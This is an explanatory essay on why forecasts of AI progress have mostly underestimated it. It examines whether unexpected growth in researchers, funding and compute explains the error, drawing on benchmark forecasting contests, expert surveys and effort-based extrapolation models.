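# Forecast error in fast-growing technical fields and the role of talent and funding growth

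## What the growth explanation claims

In 2021, forecasters predicted that by mid-2022 the best AI system would solve 12.7% of MATH, a collection of mathematics contest problems. The best system solved 50.3%, according to Jacob Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023).

Forecasts of technical progress are guesses, with a date or a number, about what a technology will be able to do. Governments and companies plan around them, so it matters if they are consistently too early or too late. In AI, forecasters have often expected results later than they came. One explanation, the growth explanation, is that they expect a technology to advance about as much as it did in recent years. Meanwhile, the number of researchers and their funding rise, so more research is done each year than the year before.

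The growth explanation is plausible, but it is too brief to test as stated. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, complained that people made many kinds of claims about the pace and drivers of AI progress, but rarely in enough detail to test. "Forecasters forgot that the field was growing" also lacks that detail. Testing it requires separating it into several claims, which means defining some terms first.

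### Errors and their direction

A forecast error is the gap between what someone predicted and what happened. O'Reilly's *Forecast Accuracy Measures* gives a simple example in which a business forecasts January sales of 300 units and sells 320, for an error of 20 units. For MATH, the error was 37.6 percentage points.

An error also has a direction. It is safer to say that progress was faster or slower than predicted than to rely on a plus or minus sign. Subtracting the forecast from the outcome gives a positive error for MATH, where the score was higher than predicted. But if someone expects a milestone in 2030 and it happens in 2026, the error is minus four years, even though progress was again faster than predicted.

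Forecast errors are systematic when they fall mostly on the same side across many forecasts, so that chance does not explain them. A single miss, even a large one, could be bad luck. Statisticians usually call systematic error bias, which McGraw Hill's textbook glossary defines as a persistent tendency for forecasts to lie above or below the actual values. Detecting bias requires recording whether each forecast was too high or too low. A forecaster who is 20 points too high one year and 20 points too low the next is inaccurate but not biased, since the two errors average to zero. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) therefore assesses bias with the mean error, which keeps the sign of each error, rather than with the average size of the errors.

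Brazilian electricity planning provides a clear example. Much of the country's power comes from dams, so planners need to know how much energy the rivers will bring. *Assessing the Optimistic Bias in the Natural Inflow Forecasts* (2024) found that official forecasts for the two main regions of the power system were too high, on average, over 12 years. The error was larger for forecasts further ahead, and in the northeast it passed 100% at the longest range. The paper attributes the error to the official model, which reverts to the historical average and so cannot follow a trend in the data. According to the growth explanation, technology forecasts contain a similar mistake.

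If each forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, ten out of ten would miss on the same side by chance about once in 500 tries (2 × ½¹⁰ ≈ 0.2%). This calculation assumes that the forecasts are independent, which forecasts about AI often are not. A single unexpectedly good system can raise the best score on several tests in the same month, and ten forecasts that failed to anticipate it are closer to one error than to ten.

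### Inputs and outputs

The inputs to research are researchers, money, computing power and data. The outputs are its results, above all better performance. For example, hiring fifty engineers raises an input, while a system that solves problems its predecessor could not is an output.

The line between inputs and outputs of research is not always clear. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey published in 2024, asked AI researchers about five inputs to progress: researcher effort, the falling cost of computation, work on training datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms. Better algorithms do help produce better systems, but they are also an output of research, so treating them only as an input hides part of what needs explaining. Funding pays for researchers' time and machines, so adding growth in funding to growth in staff and computers counts some of the same growth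 twice.

Combining inputs into a single measure of research effort, such as researcher-years or inflation-adjusted spending, avoids the double counting. Ten researchers working for three years contribute 30 researcher-years. If a laboratory's budget rises from $100 million to $121 million while salaries and equipment become 10% more expensive, its research effort has grown by 10%, not 21%.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test or run AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the word more broadly, to include chips, software and data centres. One way to measure compute is to count arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10²³ operations, according to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

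The most convenient measure of output is the benchmark, a fixed set of test problems on which developers score AI systems. MATH is one, and so is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that Steinhardt describes as running from high-school to postgraduate level. Because the problems stay the same, scores from 2021 and 2022 are comparable, and a forecaster can predict a specific score and later check it. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) builds a broader measure, an index of the state of the art across machine learning, and compares research output with the labour and compute that went into it.

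Many of the forecasts at issue come from superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record, mostly on short-term political and economic questions. The term comes from geopolitical forecasting tournaments with about 5,000 volunteers, where the organisers picked out the most consistently accurate 2%, according to *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (2022). Someone can become a superforecaster without ever having looked at an AI laboratory's budget, but the growth explanation depends on how forecasters expected such budgets to change.

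### Four links

The growth explanation is a chain of four claims:

1. Inputs to research grew fast over the period of the forecast.
2. Forecasters assumed slower growth, or none.
3. The extra inputs produced extra progress.
4. The extra progress matches the forecast error in size.

The growth explanation holds only if all four claims are true. Showing that funding grew sharply and that progress beat the forecasts supports the claim that inputs grew, but not the other three.

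The relevant growth is the growth between the day of the forecast and the day of the outcome. For the MATH forecast that window was less than a year, and a researcher hired in May 2022 could hardly have affected a score in June. It also matters whose inputs grew. The best score on a benchmark belongs to a single system, so a tenfold rise in one company's compute may matter more than a doubling of the whole field.

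Forecasters' assumptions are harder to establish. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* attributes the repeated underestimation of AI to "exponential blindness", people's difficulty in grasping how quickly a steadily multiplying quantity becomes large. The growth explanation requires a similar but more specific mistake, about inputs such as budgets and staff. Someone can misjudge how quickly AI *performance* will rise without holding any view about those inputs.

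The growth explanation also assumes that more inputs lead to faster progress. Adding researchers does not automatically speed up a field, because the remaining problems may be getting harder. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes this as a tension at the centre of forecasting, since a field may need more and more research effort just to maintain its old rate of progress. If a field doubled its staff while its problems became twice as hard, it would move at the same speed as before. A forecaster who overlooked both changes would still predict its progress correctly, so there would be no error for the growth to explain.

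The claim about size is the easiest to overlook. Unexpected growth in inputs has to explain roughly how large the forecast error was, as well as its direction. If unexpected spending added five points to the MATH score, it would account for five of the 37.6 points of error and leave the other 32.6 to something else. If the extra inputs should have produced far more progress than occurred, then something held progress back, and the forecaster made a second mistake that partly offset the first.

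### Why growth alone is not enough

Growth in research effort causes forecast error only to the extent that it differs from what the forecaster expected. If a forecaster expects effort to triple, bases the forecast on what triple the effort will achieve, and effort does triple, any error must have another cause.

Some forecasters allow for growth explicitly. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report Biological Anchors, which forecast when AI would match human abilities, included rising spending on compute, as Alexander explains. Others allow for growth without thinking about it. Someone who extends a line through ten years of benchmark scores may not mention budgets, but budgets were rising during those years and contributed to the line's slope. Depending on how the forecaster draws it, the line may already account for much of the growth to come. A forecast can therefore include growth without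 mentioning it, and only a forecast that assumes no growth supports the growth explanation.

Forecasters in other fields have a standard way to separate mistakes about inputs from other mistakes. Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos describe it in the textbook section *Forecasting with regression*. Take the forecaster's original rule for turning inputs into results, wait until the period is over, and run the same rule again with the inputs that actually occurred. The original forecast is *ex ante* (before the fact) and the rerun is *ex post* (after it). The error then splits in two:

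outcome − forecast = (rerun − forecast) + (outcome − rerun)

The first bracketed term is the error from misjudging the inputs, and the second is the error from everything else, including wrong assumptions about what inputs achieve.

Suppose a forecaster expects spending to double and predicts a benchmark score of 20%. Spending instead rises eightfold and the score reaches 50%, an error of 30 points. When the forecaster's own rule for predicting scores from spending is rerun with the eightfold rise, it gives 35%. Unexpected spending therefore accounts for 15 points of the error, and other factors account for the remaining 15. If the rerun had given 60%, unexpected spending would account for 40 points and other factors for minus 10, because the forecaster would have underestimated the rise in spending but overestimated its effect on the score.

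The method works only if the rule uses no data from the period it is supposed to predict. Otherwise an analyst could adjust the rule afterward until growth explained all of the error, or none of it. A harder problem in AI is that many forecasters never write down a rule. They give a number, or a range with probabilities, so there is nothing to rerun. For these forecasts, the split has to come from indirect evidence, namely what the forecasters said about inputs at the time and separate research on the effect of extra effort.

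### Three positions

The strongest position is that growth explains the error. On this view, a forecaster who had known the coming budgets, headcounts and compute purchases would have been about right, and rerunning many forecasts with the true inputs would give results close to the outcomes. The position also implies that in fields where inputs grew *less* than people expected, progress should, other things being equal, have been slower than predicted. If forecasters underestimated progress just as badly in fields with disappointing budgets, growth could hardly be the reason.

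A more moderate view is that growth explains part of the error. This claim is vague without a number, since "part" could mean 5% or 90%. Even a number may be less definite than it sounds. Suppose a new training method improves only very large systems. Rising budgets pay for the systems and researchers develop the method, but neither produces any gain without the other. An analyst who adds the two factors to the analysis one at a time will credit the whole gain to whichever is added second. In a case like this, a range is more accurate than a single number.

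The third position is that growth is incidental. Inputs did rise, but the forecasts would have missed anyway. For this to be true, some other mistake must be large enough to explain the misses. *What AI Can Currently Do Is Not the Story*, from the research group Epoch AI, proposes a candidate. Forecasters who extrapolate from past data anchor on what AI can already do, and so underestimate how far future systems will manage tasks that current ones cannot perform at all. Someone making this mistake could know next year's budgets and still guess too low, because they would misjudge what the systems built with that money could do.

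## How forecasts of AI progress compared with outcomes

All three positions assume that AI forecasts have mostly underestimated progress. That has largely been true since 2021, when forecasters began in earnest to predict AI benchmark scores for specific dates. But some forecasters were about right, a few expected too much, and people who underestimated AI overestimated other technologies at the same time.

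### Benchmark scores, 2021 to 2023

The forecast of 12.7% on MATH came from a contest that Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned in August 2021. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind, who earn money for accuracy, predicted the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt chose MATH, MMLU, a video-recognition test and a test on images altered to fool the system. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000.

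A year later, progress had exceeded the forecasts on three of the four benchmarks. The forecasters had predicted a score of 57.1% on MMLU, and the best system scored about 68%. They had given very low probabilities to scores as high as the actual results on MATH and MMLU. Performance improved somewhat faster than they predicted on video recognition and somewhat more slowly on the altered-image test, but neither result was very surprising.

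Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% on MATH, and the result came out on 30 June 2022, the day of the contest deadline. The previous record was about 7%. If the contest had closed a day earlier, the forecasts would have been roughly six points too high. That hardly excuses them, since they would have been far too low on any later day. But a single release raised the score by more than 40 points, so the exact size of a one-year error on one benchmark means little.

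Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which made extreme results look more surprising than they should have. But Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, also underestimated progress without such a limit. Steinhardt had paid them about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026, and they gave roughly a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3%. AI reached that score in 2022. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who had published his own predictions, judged afterwards that even without the software limit, the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile.

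Steinhardt had been surprised too. He had thought the 2021 forecasts for MATH were aggressive, and at least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because the problems were so far beyond AI. In July 2022, after seeing Minerva's score, he registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, was slightly below his median forecast (at the 41st percentile of his distribution), and the MMLU result was slightly above his median for that benchmark (at the 66th). The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters, who had an extra month and could read Steinhardt's published reasoning, again missed badly on MMLU, but not on MATH.

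Steinhardt based his forecasts partly on a list of specific ways systems might improve and estimates of how much each would add. He correctly expected larger models to drive most of the gain on MMLU. On MATH he overlooked growth in one input, forgetting that larger models would also be trained on more data. Yet his MATH forecast was not too low. He had also forgotten that the next model to set the record might be trained on less specialised mathematical text than Minerva, and it was trained on far less (1.5 billion tokens, or word fragments, against 26 billion). A forecaster can therefore miss growth in one input and still be on target because other mistakes offset it. Two forecasts are a small sample, though, and Steinhardt made them just after a very large surprise.

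### The 2022 tournament

A larger test began in the same summer. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, recruited 169 superforecasters and subject experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI:

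| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four forecasts underestimated progress, and the superforecasters' errors were larger each time. The worst miss was on the olympiad, a contest for school pupils, where superforecasters put the chance of a gold medal by then at about 1 in 43. However, the four misses are not independent, since three of the outcomes are test scores of large language models.

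Minerva's score also surprised the superforecasters. In the first round of the tournament, their 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was 55%. Minerva came within five points of that in 2022, at about the time the first-round forecasts were due, and the superforecasters then raised their forecasts. The AI experts' final median was 80%, almost exactly the figure Steinhardt chose independently.

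The tournament's participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so they did not have a general habit of underestimating technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. For machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

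In both fields the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Experts who were simply optimistic about their own field would produce the same pattern, so the AI results don't establish that experts understand their subject better. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises a similar concern about surveys of AI researchers, among whom optimists about the field may be over-represented.

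Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Even the median of all participants' forecasts, which was much more accurate than a typical individual's, did not beat the trend line. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. Trend lines do well on such questions. The overall result seems to conflict with the growth explanation, which attributes forecasters' errors to extending the past, but it does not show how trend lines would have done on MATH.

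### Surveys of AI researchers

Tournaments attract people who like forecasting. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI venues to find out what ordinary AI researchers expect. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the numbers of respondents. The best-known question asks when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A second version asks when machines could take over every *occupation*.

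| Survey | Respondents | Median date, every task | Median date, every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, describes the first series as a horizon that shrank from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. The passage of time accounts for only eight years of that 27-year drop, and the other 19 come from researchers revising their forecasts.

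These revisions are not strictly forecast errors, because nobody knows yet when machines will reach the milestone, but they carry some information. Forecasters who make full use of what they know should be as likely to revise a date later as earlier. All three revisions here went the same way, but chance alone would produce that one time in four. The question about occupations also breaks the pattern, since its median moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022.

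Over a longer period, the dates have moved in both directions. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an earlier poll, first released in 2014, in which the median respondent expected high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. By 2024, researchers had roughly returned to the date this earlier group gave, though the comparison is loose because the sample and exact question differed from those of AI Impacts.

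The gap between the two columns is harder to dismiss. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, yet in 2024 the medians were 56 years apart. Many respondents probably have no settled view for the survey to measure. The medians also depend on the analyst's judgement. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that an analyst must use judgement both to fit a full probability curve to the few points each researcher supplies and to merge the curves. The sample is another weakness. In the latest survey, 10% of the researchers invited replied, and those at the leading AI companies, who see new systems first but publish less than they used to, are probably under-represented.

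### Milestones that have come due

The surveys also asked about narrower milestones. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the predictions for the 32 milestones from 2016 and found the researchers remarkably accurate. By 2023 they had been too early on six and too late on six. They had predicted that AI would write a high-school history essay in 2023, and Alexander judged that it did so that year. The outcome fell outside their 90% range only once, when they were confident that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds and it did not.

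The forecasts in the 2022 survey, which used the same wording, were far less accurate. AI reached nine of the milestones earlier than the researchers predicted and none later, and eight of the nine fell outside the 90% range. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey closed, met five of them, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. The researchers also gave future dates for things that AI had already done. For example, they expected AI to play poker at championship level in 2027, but a program had done so in 2019.

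Alexander suspects that the 2016 result was partly luck, since it would be strange if the field had lost its foresight in six years. Between the two surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later. Researchers seem to have based their forecasts partly on how hard a task sounded, giving a few years for easy tasks, five to ten for middling ones, and about fifty for hard ones. In 2016 those estimates happened to suit the pace of AI. By 2022 the middling tasks were months away or already done, so the same estimates were far too long. Researchers also predicted the order of the tasks poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the predicted and actual order.

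The forecasts also look less accurate now than they did in 2023, when Alexander gave them a good score. The milestones that researchers had placed furthest away were still open then. One was proving new theorems as difficult as those published in top mathematics journals. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to do this in 2066, and those surveyed in 2022 expected it in 2037, but AI has already done much more than that.

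### Famous problems in mathematics

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that the median researcher in the December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. The Millennium problems are seven questions, each with a prize of $1 million. By Todd's account, AI solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast.

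This was not a freak result on one problem. By October, Todd notes, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

The 2024 survey was not an outlier. A year earlier, researchers had put the same achievement 27 years away, around 2050, as VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported. A year of rapid progress had therefore not brought the forecast date any closer. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute set up a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its founding report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gives a 60% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd, who expected faster progress than most of the panel, put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

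The panel's 60% forecast was wrong in a different way from the survey's forecast of 2054. The experts thought the event more likely than not by 2040, but it happened much sooner than they expected. If the chance is the same each year, 60% over 15 years works out to about 6% a year, so they were treating a solution by late 2026 as unlikely.

Exact terms matter for questions like this. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) has a median of December 2035 from only 17 forecasters, and it requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. The panel's question counts substantial help from AI, so a proof that a mathematician and an AI found together could satisfy it and leave the Metaculus question open. Formal validation of the Navier–Stokes solution could take several years, according to Todd, so the date on which AI "solved" the problem will depend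 on whose criteria are used.

### Scores for 2025 and 2026

The panel has also forecast benchmarks and business results. Todd compared these forecasts with outcomes in October 2026, and several were already too low, well before their deadlines.

He expected more than the typical panellist on the two benchmarks where AI surprised him most, but his forecasts for the end of 2026 were still much too low. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, he predicted 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

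The panel also forecast time horizons, which are measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is normally the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes half the time. The panel used a stricter version that requires an 80% success rate. Most forecasters expected a time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but AI systems reached that in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which still looked about right in October.

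Forecasts of AI use and revenue were also too low, but by less. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, or a similar measure) of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

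In Todd's ranking of the forecasters, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. His scoring is limited because he took part in the contest he is grading and chose which questions to discuss. But his own large misses were underestimates too. The ranking also agrees with the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave all four AI results lower probabilities than the experts did.

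### Forecasters who were about right

One group did well on benchmarks in 2025. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly readers of its newsletter and followers on social media. Epoch AI published the results:

| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
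| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
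| Share of Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, results were on average about 6.5 percentage points higher than forecast, with overestimates offsetting underestimates. For MATH in 2022, the gap was 37.6 points.

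Nearly three-quarters of the respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, much earlier than the median AI researcher did. Respondents who expected it by 2030 scored about the same on the survey as those who expected it later.

The survey's timing also helped them somewhat. Around the time it ran, OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24% and the SWE-bench Verified record from 55% to 71.7%, and the organisers updated the reference figures several weeks after the survey opened. For anyone who knew of o3, predicting 40% on FrontierMath meant expecting a rise from 24%, which was much less bold than expecting a rise from 2%.

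The most obvious miss was revenue, which respondents underestimated. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on an OpenAI number from August 2024. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew about 4.8-fold. Even from the correct starting figure, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion.

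The forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue by nearly half but got most benchmarks about right. This is a problem for a simple version of the growth explanation, because revenue helps pay for research. In one-year forecasts, a large error about revenue need not cause a large error about capability. The test is limited, since investors also fund these companies and money earned late in 2025 could only have paid for later systems.

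Respondents to the same survey also estimated the chance that the grades OpenAI gives its models for dangerous abilities would rise during 2025. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and only 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and all three grades rose.

### Forecasters who expected too much

The leaders of AI companies have mostly predicted progress somewhat too early. According to the founding report of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of these leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. So far, the leaders' predictions seem closer to the truth than the panel's. Todd estimates that someone who expected a result in six to 18 months when the leaders predicted it in six would have done well.

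Their most famous predictions fared worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website that tracks the loudest public claims, had settled five by September 2026 and counted four as misses. Three of the misses were company leaders' predictions for 2025: Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that agents would join the workforce. The fourth was neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete. All four overestimated how fast AI would progress. A list of the loudest claims will naturally include many that went too far, so the 20% success rate doesn't show how accurate leaders' forecasts are in general. The one prediction that came true was that AI would win an olympiad gold medal by 2025, to which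 superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

### Where the lag is systematic

The evidence that forecasts underestimated AI progress is strongest for generalist forecasters predicting what AI can do. Professional forecasters in 2021, superforecasters in 2022 and the panel's superforecasters in 2025 all underestimated progress on most of the benchmarks and mathematical questions whose forecast dates have passed, often by wide margins. The Forecasting Research Institute ran both the 2022 tournament and the 2025 panel, but Steinhardt's 2021 contest was separate, so a flaw in one organiser's methods cannot explain the whole pattern.

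In mass surveys since 2022, AI researchers have underestimated the pace of progress at least as badly on milestones in language, programming and mathematics. The evidence from 2016 is mixed, and forecast dates for human-level AI cannot be graded yet. Experts who enter forecasting contests do better than generalists but still tend to underestimate the pace. People who follow AI closely and forecast benchmarks only a year ahead underestimate scores by a few points or not at all, as with Steinhardt in 2022 and the AI Digest respondents in 2025.

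Almost everyone has underestimated AI companies' revenue, including bullish forecasters. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid progress, projected less revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026 than Anthropic actually earned. But forecasters were about right to expect little effect on the wider economy so far, and they overestimated public concern about AI.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from five years in which a few systems, such as Minerva and ChatGPT, caused several of the biggest surprises at once. All the forecasters were predicting a field with the same growth in budgets and computing power, so that growth can explain why some were more accurate than others only if they expected different amounts of it or disagreed about what it would achieve.

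## Why counting in calendar years goes wrong when effort grows

If a forecaster ignored growth in research, the predicted date would be only slightly too late for a goal one year away, but it could be centuries too late for a distant one.

### A fixed amount of work

Calendar-time extrapolation assumes that each coming year will bring as much progress as each past year did. If a goal needs a fixed amount of research effort, W, and the field currently puts in E a year, the forecast is T = W/E years. For example, a goal that needs 4,000 researcher-years would take a field of 100 researchers 40 years.

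Now let the field grow at a continuous rate g, so that after t years its yearly effort is E·eᵍᵗ. The total effort over those t years is

E × (eᵍᵗ − 1) / g

The field reaches its goal when this total equals W, and solving for t gives

t = ln(1 + gT) / g

If the number of researchers grows by about 22% a year (g = 0.2), the 40 years of work take 11 years, and the field ends up with 900 researchers. If it grows by about 49% a year (g = 0.4), the same work takes 7 years. A forecaster who works from expected effort rather than the number of years is using effort-based extrapolation.

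| Years needed at today's effort | g = 0.05 | g = 0.2 | g = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 22 | 11 | 7.1 |
| 400 | 61 | 22 | 13 |

Growth in effort makes little difference over a year. Even at g = 0.4, work that would take a year at constant effort takes only about two months less, so growth explains little of the forecasters' one-year miss on MATH. Effort would have to multiply within the year to matter much, and even tenfold growth would only cut the time to about six months.

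For distant goals, growth in effort also makes the completion date depend less on the difficulty of the task. Making the job ten times larger, from 40 years' work to 400, adds 360 years if effort stays constant but only 11 if it grows at a rate of 0.2 per year. A forecaster who badly misjudges a problem's difficulty can therefore be nearly right about the date, provided they have the growth rate right.

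The formula assumes that each researcher-year produces the same amount of progress, however many people are already working. If each added researcher contributes less than the last, growth saves less time than the table shows.

### Asking experts how far they have come

Nobody knows W for human-level AI. In *AI Progress Estimate*, a 2012 blog post, the economist Robin Hanson instead estimated the fraction of the distance already covered. He judged that the areas of AI he knew best had come 5–10% of the way to human abilities in 20 years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few colleagues with as much experience roughly agreed. At that pace, the whole distance takes 20/0.10 = 200 years or 20/0.05 = 400 years, including the first 20. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and maybe a great many centuries, "at current rates of progress".

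Over the next five years he asked more experts the question. Specialists in robotic grasping and computer-assisted training reported less than 1% in 20 years, while Claire Cardie reported 20% for natural language processing. Boi Faltings said computers had passed human level 20 years earlier in constraint satisfaction, where a program looks for a solution that meets a set of conditions.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the same arithmetic to Hanson's answers and to those of machine-learning researchers in its 2016 survey. The results differ by a factor of ten:

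| Respondents | Number | Median years to human level, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's informal survey, 2012–2017 | about 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the subfield | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in the subfield | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the subfield | 69 | 24 |

Hanson had asked only people with at least 20 years' experience, which seems to explain part of the gap. AI Impacts suggests that veterans may give longer estimates because most progress was recent, so a 20-year average includes many slow years. Alternatively, newcomers may overrate what has happened since they arrived. Only eight people in the 2016 survey had 20 years' experience, so their figure of 142 years is rough.

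### A thousandfold growth in compute

Mark Xu, in an essay based on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, objected that Hanson's 20 years were unusual because the compute available for AI research had grown about a thousandfold. Extending the same pace of progress for 372 years means assuming that compute will keep growing at the same rate.

Xu and Shulman worked out how much compute that would be. If the price of computation keeps falling tenfold every 7.7 years, a given sum will buy 10⁴⁸ times as much after 372 years. If the world economy keeps growing at 3.5% a year and spending on the largest training run grows with it, that spending will be about 10⁵ times as large. Together, these give 10⁵³ times GPT-3's 10²³ operations, or 10⁷⁶ operations for the largest training run.

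For comparison, Ajeya Cotra has estimated that all the animal nervous systems in the history of evolution performed about 10⁴¹ operations. Evolution produced human intelligence with that much, so it is hard to believe that engineers would need 10³⁵ times more. Xu and Shulman acknowledge that the extrapolation exceeds physical limits, but they argue that anyone who reads "5% in 20 years" as a constant pace must accept something similar. Even the 2016 veterans' figure of 142 years would imply about 10⁴³ operations, more than Cotra's estimate for evolution.

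They conclude that experts' estimates of percentage progress toward human-level AI don't represent equal steps. When something grows exponentially, most of the distance is covered near the end. For example, $1 growing at 10% a year takes 217 years to reach $1 billion and only another 24 to reach $10 billion, so the investor has a tenth of the final sum when nine-tenths of the wait is over. Evolution may have been similar. Chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of evolution's timespan had passed, yet people would probably rate a chimpanzee-level AI as much less than 90% of the way to human level.

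Growing effort also shortens the forecast for a field that has covered 5% of the distance to its goal. Suppose the share covered is proportional to all the effort ever put in, and this total grows at a continuous 15% a year. The total must then rise 20-fold, which takes ln(20)/0.15, or about 20 years. If the first 5% took 20 years, a straight-line forecast gives another 380. If the field has instead covered 10% in those 20 years, the forecasts are about 15 years with growth and 180 on a straight line. The experts' uncertainty between 5% and 10% therefore moves the straight-line date by 200 years and the growth-based date by less than five.

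However, this model also implies that progress should visibly speed up. At 15% growth, the second of the two decades would produce about 4.5 times as much progress as the first, and an expert who had worked through both would almost certainly notice. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress in their subfield was accelerating. But of the nine Hanson veterans whose answers AI Impacts could count, only four saw acceleration, while three saw a steady pace and two saw a slowdown.

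### Hanson's case

If inputs grew a thousandfold and progress was steady, then each equal step forward must have taken the same multiple of the effort that went into the previous one. *What if we could automate invention?* gives a simple example where everyone works full time on inventing, the population doubles every century, and each step of technological progress takes twice as many inventor-years as the one before. Technology then advances one step per century, indefinitely. Extrapolating by calendar time would be exactly right here, but only because the population kept doubling.

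Hanson takes inputs into account by counting the remaining distance in doublings of the world economy as well as in years. At one doubling every 15 years, three centuries contain 20 doublings, and if the economy began to double every month, he would expect AI to progress much faster too. His forecast of two to four centuries is therefore an amount of input growth converted into years at the historical rate. He also thought that better hardware drove part of AI's progress and that hardware would improve more slowly in coming decades. If so, a straight-line extrapolation would give a date that is too early rather than too late.

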